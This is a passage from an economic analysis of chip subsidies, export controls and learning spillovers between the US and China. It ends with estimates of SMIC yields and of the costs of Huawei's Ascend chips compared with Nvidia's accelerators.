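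The learning curve is a somewhat weaker reason for subsidies than it appears, because companies can anticipate it too. A company that expects extra production now to lower its later costs will accept thin margins or losses without state help. If it can borrow enough and keeps all the benefit of what it learns, learning alone gives the government little reason to subsidize it. The strategic argument remains, since a subsidy can still make a rival retreat.

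Protecting the home market can have the same effect as a subsidy, because domestic sales give companies the experience that later makes their exports cheap. Brander describes Baldwin and Krugman's simulation of the market for 16K memory chips, which first shipped in 1976. They estimated that Japan's trade barriers were equivalent to a 26% tariff. In their model, no Japanese industry emerged without the barriers. The barriers still left Japan worse off overall, because its buyers paid more and the protected market attracted too many producers, each with too little output to learn quickly. Gaining an industry through protection can therefore make a country poorer, at least if only profits and prices are counted.

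The example so far assumes that the subsidised company keeps everything it learns to itself. With spillovers, some of that know-how also lowers the rival's costs. With a subsidy of 15, the rival's profit returns to 400 if spillovers cut its unit cost by 7.5, from 40 to 32.5. The subsidising country then earns 344, less than the 400 it started with, unless its own company's costs have also fallen. Any larger cut in the rival's costs leaves the rival better off than before the subsidy. A government that pays for learning therefore has a reason to stop it from spreading.

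Goldberg and colleagues suggest several routes by which chip know-how crosses borders, including customers who order from foundries in more than one country, equipment suppliers, licensing and the hiring of foreign engineers. Their estimates point to substantial spillovers, but companies and governments can block most of these routes. If they do, the unsubsidised rival loses sales to the subsidised company (business stealing) without the compensating fall in costs. Foreign buyers may still benefit from cheaper or better chips.

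### Export controls as a way to raise a rival's costs

A government can also gain an advantage by making the other country's company less efficient. Suppose a control on an input raises the rival's unit cost from 40 to 55 and neither country pays a subsidy. The home company increases its output to 25 units, the rival cuts its output to 10, and the price rises to 65.

| | Subsidy of 15 to the home company | Control that adds 15 to the rival's cost |
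|---|---|---|
| Home country's income | 450 | 625 |
| Rival country's income | 225 | 100 |
| Buyers' gain | 1,012.5 | 612.5 |
| World total | 1,687.5 | 1,337.5 |

The home country does better with the control than with its best subsidy, and its taxpayers pay nothing. But compared with no policy, buyers lose 187.5 and the world loses 262.5.

The 625 figure leaves out the revenue from selling the input. If the home country used to supply it at a profit of m for each of the rival's 20 units, a ban costs it 20 × m. The home company gains 225, so the ban is a net gain only if m is below 11.25. In the United States, the toolmakers that lose Chinese orders are also different companies from the chipmakers that gain, and they get no share of that gain.

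*Vertical Foreclosure and International Trade Policy* (Spencer and Jones, 1991) examines whether a company that makes both an input and the final product should sell the input to a rival. If the rival has no other source, cutting off supply gives the company a monopoly. In the example, it would sell 30 units at 70 and earn 900. If producers in the rival's country can easily expand their own supply of the input, selling is always better, because cutting off supply would lose the input sales without removing the competitor.

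A rival government's tariff on the finished product also favours selling the input as a way around the tariff. Accelerators are an input for AI companies. If American AI companies can sell little in China anyway, withholding chips wins them few customers there, and the commercial benefit has to come from other countries where American and Chinese AI companies compete.

American computer makers faced such a squeeze in the 1980s. Spencer and Jones describe how Japanese suppliers, which controlled about 80% of the market for DRAM memory chips, restricted exports with their government's help. The American companies had to cut production and raise prices. Toshiba and NEC, which made both memory and computers, gained from higher chip prices and weaker competition in computers.

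The home country may also buy what the rival makes. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) studied policies that lower foreign productivity, with the US chip controls as their main example. In their basic model, many companies compete in every industry, so there are no profits to shift, and each good comes from whichever country makes it more cheaply.

A small cut in foreign productivity then makes Americans poorer, because they still import the good and pay more for it. If the cut is large enough to stop foreign production, the United States makes the good instead. This increases demand for American labour and raises American wages relative to foreign ones, so an hour of American work buys more of every other import. But the good now costs more to make than it did abroad before the cut. When the three economists applied an extended version of the model to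 semiconductors, partial sabotage lowered US real income and complete sabotage raised it.

The loss from partial sabotage applies to goods that Americans buy from China, such as mature chips. It matters less for advanced accelerators, which the United States hardly imports from China. The model also leaves out learning and any response by the foreign government. These are serious omissions because China has spent years trying to overcome the policy.

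### The control as protection for the rival

Blocking sales to a country gives its own producers a protected market. Suppose an accelerator is sold in China, with the same demand as before. An American company can make each unit for 40, and a Chinese company can make it for 70. With free trade, the American company sells 30 units at 70 and makes a profit of 900, while the Chinese company sells nothing.

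Washington now bans the sale. The Chinese company becomes the only seller and sells 15 units at 85, for a profit of 225. Chinese buyers' gain falls from 450 to 112.5, so China as a whole is 112.5 worse off at first. The American company loses its entire profit of 900.

The Chinese company has also started to learn. If its costs fall by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles, it needs about two and a half doublings, an almost sixfold increase, to get from 70 to 40. The American company's costs may keep falling through sales elsewhere, in which case catching up takes longer or never happens. If the Chinese company does catch up, it can compete in third countries as well.

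This is the infant-industry argument for tariffs, except that the foreign government supplies the protection. Rodrik and Yoon (1989), in *Strategic Trade Policy When Domestic Firms Compete Against Vertically Integrated Rivals*, reached a related result from the seller's side, using a model in which a company can either buy an input from its foreign rival or pay to develop its own. Under reasonable assumptions about costs, the rival always sells unless refusing would give it a monopoly of the final product. If the company could develop a substitute, the rival would lose the sales by refusing and still face a competitor.

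Some evidence suggests that Chinese firms respond to US export controls by spending more on R&D. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 US rule on dual-use goods raised their R&D spending by 49%.

Whether export controls mainly protect Chinese firms or raise their costs depends on which step of production they cover. A ban on finished accelerators protects Huawei from Nvidia. A ban on lithography machines or HBM raises Huawei's costs and slows its learning, although it also protects Chinese makers of tools and memory. If Washington's only aim were to keep Chinese accelerator makers weak, the example would favour selling chips while withholding tools. But selling chips conflicts with limiting how much compute China has now, because every accelerator sold adds to it. Beijing can also restore the protection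 itself, as it did in 2026 when it restricted purchases of the H200.

### Markets with network effects

Some products become more useful as more people adopt them. An accelerator is an example, because programmers write more software for a chip that many customers own. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, added this network effect to a model of two companies in two countries. Both governments can subsidise research, and all the buyers live in the home country, which can also tax or subsidise imports. The price of a company's product is

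price = a + r − (1 − b) × own output − m × rival's output

where a is basic demand and r is the quality added by research. The network effect is b, and a larger b means that selling more units lowers the price by less. The products are close substitutes when m is near 1, unrelated when it is 0 and complements when it is negative.

Each buyer ignores the benefit that their purchase brings to other users, so people buy too little. A subsidy can correct this. If the products are unrelated, the home government's best subsidy for cost-cutting research is

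1 / (1 + 2 × (1 − b))

of the research bill, or a third without a network effect and half when b is 0.5. The two governments' subsidies also encourage each other. If the products are related, a higher subsidy rate at home raises the best rate abroad, whereas in the Brander–Spencer example the other country's subsidy lowers it.

Hashimzade and Sun then compared the case where the two countries' policies compete with the case where neither country has a policy. The home country gained from policy competition throughout. With moderately close substitutes (m = 0.25), the foreign country lost at every strength of network effect they could test. With almost unrelated products (m = 0.01), its loss shrank as the network effect grew and eventually became a gain. Both countries also gained when the products were complements and the network effect was strong enough. Mutual gains were more common when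 research improved the product than when it cut production costs, because better products raise demand directly.

This is limited comfort for the main US–China contest. Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs do much the same job, so they are substitutes. Hashimzade and Sun found that with substitutes, both countries gain only if the importer subsidises imports, but Washington and Beijing are restricting them. The result fits memory and accelerators better because they are complements. A Chinese subsidy that makes memory cheaper can raise demand for American accelerators, even as it takes sales from Micron. The numbers only illustrate what is possible, and do not estimate how strong network effects in chips are.

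### When a subsidy race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by choosing a certain action, whatever the other does, but if both choose it, both end up worse off than if neither had. The Brander–Spencer example is a prisoner's dilemma if each government can pay either no subsidy or 12 a unit. The table gives one country's income.

| | Other country pays nothing | Other country pays 12 |
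|---|---|---|
| Own government pays nothing | 400 | 256 |
| Own government pays 12 | 448 | 288 |

Each country does better by subsidizing, whatever the other does. But if both subsidize, each ends up with 288, less than the 400 each would get if neither did. Spencer and Brander (1983) found the same problem with research subsidies in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*.

Much of this depends on assuming that all the buyers live in other countries. Suppose instead that half of them live in each subsidising country. Without subsidies, each country gets 400 from its company and 400 as its share of the buyers' gain, or 800 in total. If both pay the subsidy of 12, each gets 288 from its company after subtracting the subsidy and 576 from the buyers' gain, or 864 in total. Both countries are then richer than they would be without subsidies, as long as raising a dollar of tax costs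 the economy less than about $1.22. Ignoring the extra cost of raising taxes, each country gains at these subsidy rates if it has more than about 32% of the world's buyers.

The United States and China buy a lot of AI hardware, so a subsidy race should do them less harm than the basic example implies. But when controls and quotas separate their markets, American buyers don't benefit from cheaper Ascends, and Chinese buyers can't import the chips that subsidised American factories make. Separation also limits how much business each country's firms can take from the other's. Both governments then pay to duplicate an industry, and whether either gains depends mostly on what happens inside its own borders. Memory and mature chips cross borders more easily, so subsidies for them are likely to affect the other country more.

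The dilemma also disappears when firms compete on price, because both governments then prefer export taxes to subsidies. Spillovers can remove it too, if each country's spending lowers the other's costs enough.

Governments in a real prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they face it repeatedly. Brander describes work by Collie in which each government refrains from subsidising because it expects the other to retaliate. Suppose each government earns 400 a round under the agreement, while one that breaks it earns 450 once and 288 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice for a government that values each round at more than about 31% of the one before. That threshold is low, but the threat of retaliation works only if each side can see how much the other is spending on subsidies. Chinese subsidies are hard to trace, so an agreement would be difficult to police.

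### What national security adds

These models cover profits, prices and tax money. Brander explicitly leaves out the military meaning of "strategic", and Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman treat defence motives as outside their model. Including security changes the calculation in at least two ways.

A government may value a rival's loss for its own sake. The Biden administration said it wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. If the home country used to earn 15 on each input it sold, the control that raises the rival's cost to 55 makes the home country lose 75 overall and the rival lose 300. The control is a mistake on economic grounds alone, but a government would still impose it if it valued each dollar the rival lost at more than 25 cents.

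This attitude also makes a truce harder to reach. A government that cares only about its lead sees 400 for each country as no better than 288 for each, so it has nothing to gain from ending the race. It also counts spillovers that benefit both sides as a loss.

Domestic production is also a form of insurance. Suppose a factory wastes $4 billion in peacetime but would save the country $50 billion if Taiwan were blockaded. If the chance of a blockade during the factory's life is 10%, the expected saving is $5 billion and the factory is worth building. At 5%, the expected saving is only $2.5 billion, so it isn't worth building unless the government will pay extra to avoid a disaster. The decision depends on the probability of a blockade and the damage it would do, and neither can be estimated from chip prices or company accounts.

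## Estimates from models fitted to industry data

Economists can estimate roughly what a company's product costs to make from its prices, its sales and how its buyers respond to price changes. If that cost is lower than the company's technology, wages and experience would suggest, a subsidy may explain the difference. Economists can use this method to detect support that doesn't appear in public accounts. They also use it to estimate learning and spillovers, which largely determine how much one country's subsidy hurts another.

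The approach grew out of work on memory chips. In their 1988 simulation of the 16K memory market, Baldwin and Krugman treated Japan's trade barriers as equivalent to a 26% tariff, a figure they had to infer from companies' sales because the barriers were largely informal. In 1994 Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated learning across several generations of DRAM chips. They found that a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and that know-how passed as easily between companies in different countries as between companies in the same country. Each doubling of experience cut unit cost by 20% to 30%, according to Goldberg and colleagues, who use the same learning equation.

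### From the price of a wafer to a subsidy

The February 2026 version of the study by Goldberg and colleagues, which also contains the count of chip policies, applies the method to foundries. It uses a confidential survey in which chip designers without factories report what they paid for wafers. The survey's 17,089 quarterly responses run from 2004 to 2019 and cover about a fifth of the wafers such companies buy. The survey records each wafer's country of origin but not its foundry, so the model treats each country as a single company. This is a reasonable approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, and for China, where SMIC does.

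The five economists first estimated demand, relying on price differences that came from wages and past output. They assume that these affect a foundry's costs but not the unmeasured quality of its wafers. Comparing all prices with quantities would mislead, because better wafers may both cost more and sell more. They found that if one country's foundries raise their price for a given technology by 1%, those foundries lose about 16% of their sales of it.

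The next step is to infer cost from price. In a single period without learning,

cost = price × (1 − 1/ε)

where ε is the percentage of sales a foundry loses when it raises its price by 1%, adjusted for its market share. With 10% of the market, which was China's share in the survey, ε is about 14.5, so a wafer that sells for $1,000 costs about $931 to make. With Taiwan's 56%, ε is about 9.4 and the cost is about $893.

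A foundry also has a reason to charge less today, because extra output lowers its later costs. The formula therefore understates the true cost, so the model adds back the value of those future savings. Without this motive, Taiwan's prices would have been about 9% higher, China's about 5% and Japan's about 2%.

The model then explains each cost as a product of several factors:

cost = country × technology × quarter × quality^0.24 × wage^0.11 × experience^−0.36

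The technology factor accounts for the node and wafer size, and the quarter factor accounts for the prices of materials traded worldwide. Goldberg and colleagues interpret a low value of the remaining factor, country, as a production subsidy.

### Who foundries learn from

Experience in this model is more than a foundry's own output of a product. Counting everything made in the past, it is roughly

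own output on this node + 0.18 × own output on other nodes + 0.14 × other countries' output on this node

Doubling experience multiplies cost by 2^−0.364, or 0.78, so the learning rate is about 22%. The estimate depends heavily on which sources of learning the model includes.

| Sources of learning allowed | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output on the same node | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
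| Also own output on other nodes | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output on the same node | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

The rate rises because of how latecomers set prices. On the 90-nanometre node, Taiwan and Japan started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which declined slowly. If foundries learned only from their own output, this slow decline would mean that Chinese foundries were learning very little. But if foundries also learned from others, the Chinese ones already had much of the know-how when they started.

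If foundries elsewhere have already made 1 million wafers on a node, a newcomer starts with the equivalent of 140,000 wafers of experience. Its first 10,000 wafers reduce its cost by only about 2.5%, so its price barely changes.

A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made in another country. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as the foundry has, so foreign experience probably contributes more to its learning in total than its own does.

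Chinese prices would also start low and fall slowly if Beijing subsidised wafers in the first years on a node and withdrew the money as costs fell. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that other latecomers also entered at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan. This makes an explanation specific to China unlikely, though it is weaker evidence against the possibility that governments in several latecomer countries all subsidised entry.

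The estimates have also changed a lot between versions. In a 2024 article for the Taipei Times, Pinelopi Goldberg wrote that learning was more specific to a company than to a node. The slides for *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, 2025) gave a learning rate of 44%, with an interval from 21% to 60%, and a foreign wafer added a twentieth as much to a foundry's learning as one of its own. Four months later, the estimated rate was 22%, and learning on the same node had become the strongest channel. Cross-border spillovers appear in all three accounts, so there is better evidence that they exist than there is for how large they are.

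### What remains after experience and wages

After adjusting for wages, quality and experience, average costs over 2004–2019 were lower than Taiwan's by 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China, 6.2% in Singapore, 4.9% in Europe and 4.3% in the United States. If these gaps are subsidies, China's support was typical for a chipmaking country and exceeded US support by about two percentage points of cost. In the October 2025 slides, the difference between China and the United States was only half a percentage point.

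All of these figures are relative to Taiwan. If Taiwan also subsidised production, every country's true subsidy was higher than its gap. Anything else that lowers a country's production costs, such as low electricity prices or better management, would also look like a subsidy.

The model also misses some of China's most important support because it measures only subsidies that lower the cost of making one more wafer. Research grants don't do that directly, and neither does a state fund that pays for a factory in return for shares. Ten of the sixteen years in the sample came before the Big Fund existed. The result is good evidence that China wasn't paying unusually large production subsidies to foundries during the sample period, but it provides little evidence about the Big Fund or spending since 2019, so it doesn't contradict the OECD's high figures for Chinese chip companies in 2021 and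 2022.

Goldberg and colleagues leave the model's natural next use, simulating a subsidy race between two countries, to future work. In August 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research was still distributing the February text of the study, but the abstract now on its website is about measuring policy. That abstract still mentions the fear of a wasteful subsidy race, but no longer mentions the learning estimates or the plan to simulate such a race. The study therefore leaves open whether chip subsidies in one country help or hurt foundries in another once learning and lost sales are both counted.

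### Spillovers under export controls

The spillover estimates come from a period when know-how moved fairly freely. In Goldberg's example, TSMC works closely with ASML to tune ASML's machines for a new node, ASML learns from this, and SMIC benefits when it later buys from ASML.

Export controls block many of the routes by which know-how spreads, which is partly their purpose. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026) describes the problem as multinational companies strengthening a rival state without considering the strategic harm.

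The learning equation gives a rough estimate of how much SMIC's costs would rise without spillovers from other foundries. Suppose SMIC has made 100,000 wafers on a new node and foundries elsewhere have made 1 million. Ignoring other nodes, SMIC's experience is equivalent to 240,000 wafers with spillovers and 100,000 without them, so losing them raises its unit cost by about 37%. This is probably an upper limit on the effect of a real export control, since some knowledge would still spread through publications, hiring and older machines.

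Controls may also cut foreign foundries off from what Chinese foundries learn. This loss is likely to be small at first on advanced nodes, where China has produced little, but could be larger on mature nodes, where China produces far more.

The 2004–2019 data are a poor guide to accelerators. They end before Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and before the broad export controls of October 2022. They cover wafer prices but not advanced packaging or memory, including HBM. They also mix phone chips, simple controllers and processors. The learning rate may still be about right for SMIC's advanced nodes, but nobody has tested it on a foundry working without EUV machines.

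### What Chinese shipbuilding subsidies bought

The most complete application of the method to a Chinese industry is Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur's study of shipbuilding, *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025). They used company data from 1998 to 2014 to estimate shipyards' costs of building ships, expanding and entering the business. They took the subsidy to be the fall in these costs after 2006, when Beijing made shipbuilding a strategic industry. They then simulated the world industry with and without each kind of support.

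China's shipbuilding subsidies came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue. The returns below are Chinese shipyards' long-run profits per yuan of subsidy. A subsidy that existing companies kept entirely as profit would return 1 yuan per yuan.

| Subsidy | Amount, 2006–2013 | Profit gained per yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, such as cheap land for new shipyards | 431 billion yuan | 0.32 if used alone |
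| Production, such as cheap steel and export credit | 156 billion yuan | 0.50 if used alone |
| Investment, such as cheap long-term loans | 37 billion yuan | 0.74 if used alone |
| All three together | 624 billion yuan | 0.18 |

Most of the money went to entry subsidies, the least effective kind. They attracted small, high-cost shipyards, many of which later sat idle. With subsidies, 143 companies entered, compared with the 64 that would have entered without them. Production and investment subsidies then kept these weak companies in business, so the combination did worse than any single subsidy.

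Production and investment subsidies look better if the aim was sales rather than profit, since each yuan of subsidy raised revenue by about 1.5 yuan. Sales may matter more than profit to local officials, whose promotions often depend on output targets.

About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that other countries would have built. South Korea's market share fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Their shipyards lost 144 billion yuan in profit, nearly as much as the 153 billion yuan that Chinese shipyards gained in gross profit. Shipowners worldwide gained 290 billion yuan from lower prices, but few of them were Chinese.

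Better timing and targeting would have raised the return on China's shipbuilding subsidies. Subsidies during the 2009–2013 slump would have returned 70%, compared with 38% during the preceding boom, when Beijing spent 90% of the money. After 2013, supporting only the 56 most profitable shipyards would have returned 71%, compared with 37% for supporting all of them. The government published a list of favoured shipyards, but only 31 of the 56 that Barwick and colleagues examined were among the most profitable.

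The 18% return on shipbuilding subsidies shouldn't be applied to chips. Barwick and colleagues found no learning by doing in Chinese shipyards, where the technology was mature, and profit margins were thin. The two main economic arguments for subsidising a foundry, learning and profit shifting, therefore barely applied to shipbuilding. China also uses many of the chips it makes, so its own buyers would get more of the benefit from lower prices than they did with ships.

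The findings on entry carry over better, at least to mature chips. Provinces that each want a chip factory can attract the same kind of small, high-cost company, and chip demand also booms and slumps. The findings apply less well to advanced foundries because so few companies can enter. The US tax credit is closest to the investment subsidy, which performed best for ships, although a company can also use it to build its first American factory.

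The return on support for shipbuilding includes more than shipbuilders' profits. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the larger world fleet cut freight rates by about 6% for bulk carriers and raised China's trade by about 5%, or $144 billion a year. They didn't calculate how much richer this made China. Cheap chips could similarly benefit the industries that use them, and a study of chipmakers' profits alone would not include that benefit.

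### Tariffs and subsidies across the whole economy

Industry models hold the rest of the economy fixed. In *Trade wars and industrial policy competitions*, Ju, Ma and two colleagues instead model 44 sectors in the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, India, Brazil and the rest of the world. Each sector buys from the others, and workers can move between sectors but not between countries. The model reproduces actual trade and production in a base year, and the economists then change tariffs and subsidies to estimate the effects.

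The main assumption is that a sector becomes more productive as it grows. Doubling the size of the sector that includes chips, computers and other electronics cuts its unit cost by about a third if wages and input prices stay the same. This gives China a reason to subsidise the industries in Made in China 2025, its 2015 plan for advanced manufacturing. The best uniform subsidy for China is 7.96% of sales.

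The table shows the percentage change in welfare, which is roughly what a country's people can buy with their income. Each government chooses its best policy given what the other does, and the tariffs apply only to these industries.

| Policy | Starting point | China | US | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China subsidises | No subsidies | +2.47 | +0.44 | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| US and China both set tariffs | China already subsidises | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
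| Both set tariffs and the US also subsidises | China already subsidises | −0.16 | +0.26 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Both set tariffs and subsidies | No subsidies | +2.51 | +0.44 | +0.01 | −0.40 |

The United States gains from Chinese subsidies because it buys cheaper goods, especially finished ones. The cheaper goods raise American welfare by 1.26%, while the shrinking of US advanced industries lowers it by 0.84%. Japan loses because it competes with China in many of the same products and saves less from cheaper imports.

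In this model, a subsidy race makes both countries richer, unlike in the basic Brander–Spencer example. But even with a US subsidy of 9.4%, American output in the targeted industries falls by 14%, while Chinese output more than doubles. A government that wanted the factories at home would consider this a failure. The American gain also depends on American buyers still being able to get Chinese goods, and the model doesn't include export controls.

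The size of these effects depends mostly on the assumed benefit of scale. Ju and colleagues took their main estimates of that benefit from a study of Colombian import data. With another published set of estimates, China's best subsidy drops from 7.96% to 1.07%, and if scale brings no benefit, China loses by subsidising.

The researchers prefer the larger estimates partly because these, combined with the assumption that China subsidises optimally, better match how Chinese industry changed after 2015. This support is fairly weak because the direct subsidies they could observe were below 0.5% of revenue in every sector. With those subsidies, China gains 0.25% and the United States 0.01%. Including loans, land and state equity would raise the subsidy rate, but nobody knows whether the true rate comes close to 8%. The direction of the American effect looks more reliable than its size, as long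 as trade stays open.

In this model, trade doesn't spread ideas between countries. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, added this effect and used patent citations to measure how knowledge follows goods. They found that trade barriers do substantially more damage when lost innovation and diffusion are included. They also found a trade-off for Washington, since the tariffs that slow China's technology most are not the ones that help American innovation most.

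### How much risk justifies an American factory

*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) puts a value on having advanced foundries at home if trade stops, which neither the foundry estimates nor the trade models do. In Miao's model, companies invest in research to move up one node at a time and decide where to build factories. If trade then breaks down, each factory can serve only its local market.

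A US subsidy of 25% of investment, the original rate of the CHIPS Act credit, is best if the chance of a breakdown is 35%. It then raises American welfare, measured as the benefit to chip buyers minus the cost of the subsidy, by 6%. About 85% of the gain comes from added capacity and the rest from faster innovation. If the risk is lower, the best subsidy is smaller, because American taxpayers pay for capacity that mostly serves buyers elsewhere.

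By this reasoning, the current 35% credit is justified only if the chance of disruption is above 35%, and the grants that many companies also receive raise that threshold. A government that also valued military supply could accept a lower threshold, since the model includes only the benefits to ordinary chip buyers.

Miao also finds large spillovers, using the dates when companies reached each node instead of wafer prices. Miao estimates that a follower pays only 22% of what the leader pays for comparable research, which supports the view that cutting off knowledge could slow China considerably.

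The CHIPS Act also restricts its recipients from expanding chip production in China. Miao simulated this by preventing leading non-Chinese companies from building there and reducing knowledge spillovers to Chinese companies. If trade then breaks down, Chinese foundries face no foreign competition in their home market, which Miao puts at 22% of world demand for advanced chips. The extra sales can pay for research and help them catch up. Whether the restriction slows or helps them depends on how much knowledge it blocks and how likely trade is to break down.

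## Engineering estimates of what AI computing costs in each country

Analysts can also estimate the cost of compute by adding up the cost of its parts: the wafer, the chips that fail, the memory, the packaging, the server and the electricity. This method doesn't need a long sales history, so it works for new accelerators. But most of the prices are secret, and a wrong guess about one can reverse the result.

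### From a wafer to a working chip

The wafer cost of each working chip depends on the yield:

cost per good chip = wafer price / (candidate chips × yield)

Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 60 large chips.

| Yield | Good chips | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | $185 |
| 40% | 24 | $417 |
| 20% | 12 | $833 |

Yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area, then

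yield = e^(−D × A)

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, applied this to a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect rate. So would about 18% of the dies (single pieces of silicon) for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which measure roughly 665 square millimetres, and 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies for the newer Ascend 950.

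Each accelerator contains two of these dies. Shrinking them roughly halves Huawei's cost per square millimetre of working silicon, but leaves each accelerator with less silicon for computing. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire notes that the 950 has lower total processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips at scale. The yield formula shows why a customer of a struggling foundry would choose smaller dies.

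SMIC's wafers probably cost more to process as well. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's best process, N+3, and compared it with a chip from N6, an older TSMC process. SMIC fits slightly more transistors into each square millimetre, 113 million against 108 million. It does this without EUV machines by turning each printed line into four on its finest wiring layer, where TSMC only has to double them. Because of these extra steps, Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 doesn't match N6 on cost, but they don't estimate the difference. An anonymous tipster quoted by Wccftech put the extra cost at 50% for SMIC's planned 5-nanometre process, a plausible figure but weak evidence.

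If the $10,000 wafer cost $15,000 at SMIC and 40% of the chips worked, each good chip would cost $625, more than three times the cost with the cheaper wafer and a 90% yield. The price Huawei pays also depends on SMIC's bargaining position. SMIC's factories were running at 93.7% of capacity when it raised its prices in the summer of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

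### What anyone knows about SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish yields for AI chips. The public figures come from news reports and one bank, relayed by Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024), TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026 as China accelerates domestic hardware*.

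| Chip | Yield | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 50% | Unattributed, November 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | 20% | Reuters' sources, November 2024 |
| Huawei's latest Ascends | nearly 40%, up from 20% a year before | Financial Times, February 2025 |
| SMIC's AI chips | 30% | Morgan Stanley's forecast for the end of 2025 |
| Cambricon's largest dies | about 20% | Bloomberg, late 2025 |
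| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | above 60% | Test runs |

Some of the disagreement may come from whether people are counting single dies or finished 910C chips, each of which consists of two 910B dies. If half of the dies worked and Huawei joined them without testing them first, a quarter of the pairs would work, which is close to the 20% that Reuters reported. A manufacturer can avoid most of this loss by testing the dies and discarding the bad ones before packaging.

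It's also unclear which manufacturer's yields these are. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls and used them while SMIC was still increasing production. A report that "Ascend yields" reached 40% in early 2025 could therefore partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

TSMC's figure isn't a fair comparison either, because test runs on a new process often use small chips, which have higher yields. The most useful benchmark is probably the 60% yield that the Financial Times called normal for chips like the Ascend. Compared with that, SMIC's large dies cost 1.5 to 3 times as much per good chip, before any difference in wafer price. All of the SMIC figures are at least a year old, and its yields have presumably improved since.

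### Memory, packaging and the rest of the bill

Low yields raise the price of a finished accelerator less than the table of chip costs suggests, because the processor dies are a small part of its cost.

Take an accelerator with two 400-square-millimetre dies and 144 gigabytes of HBM, like the best version of the Ascend 950. A wafer holds about 140 such dies. At $10,000 a wafer and a 35% yield, the pair costs about $410. HBM at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price for smuggled memory, adds $2,160. Suppose packaging costs another $500 and 80% of the packages work, the rate Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. Then

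(410 + 2,160 + 500) / 0.8 ≈ $3,840

A failed package wastes the memory inside it too, so improving the packaging yield to 95% would save about $600. If the die yield fell from 35% to 20%, the manufacturing cost would rise by about $380, or 10%, but that is only 2% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes Huawei charges. The rest of the price, after manufacturing, pays for research, software, testing and profit.

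Low yields do more harm by limiting how many accelerators Huawei can make. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascends. If each wafer holds about 80 of the older, larger dies, that would be enough for about a million 910Cs a year at a 30% yield. Each ten-point change in yield would raise or lower output by about 340,000. This estimate holds only while dies are the scarcest part, and in 2026 HBM is scarcer.

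Because of that shortage, Huawei already sells a version of the chip, the 950PR, with cheaper memory. That memory delivers 1,600 gigabytes a second, compared with 4,000 for the HBM version, the 950DT. Huawei aims the 950PR at the stage where a model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic.

### Huawei's and Nvidia's current systems

Epoch AI compared the 950DT, a chip Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, with Nvidia's B300. It measured their 8-bit speed in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022. The prices used for both chips are assumptions.

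| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| 8-bit speed, H100-equivalents | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Power, with a share of the server | about 1.8 kW | about 2 kW |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Price per 1,000 gigabytes a second | $5,000 | $5,000 |

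The power figures are rougher than the speed figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile of one of Huawei's data centres, projects that a building with about 76,000 of the 950DTs will need 135 megawatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The Nvidia figure is for a rack of 72 GB200s, the generation before the B300.

The B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The two chips deliver equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Training a model and reading long prompts depend mostly on arithmetic. Writing an answer depends more on bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly. A Chinese company that mainly serves answers to users may therefore face a much smaller cost disadvantage than one that trains large models.

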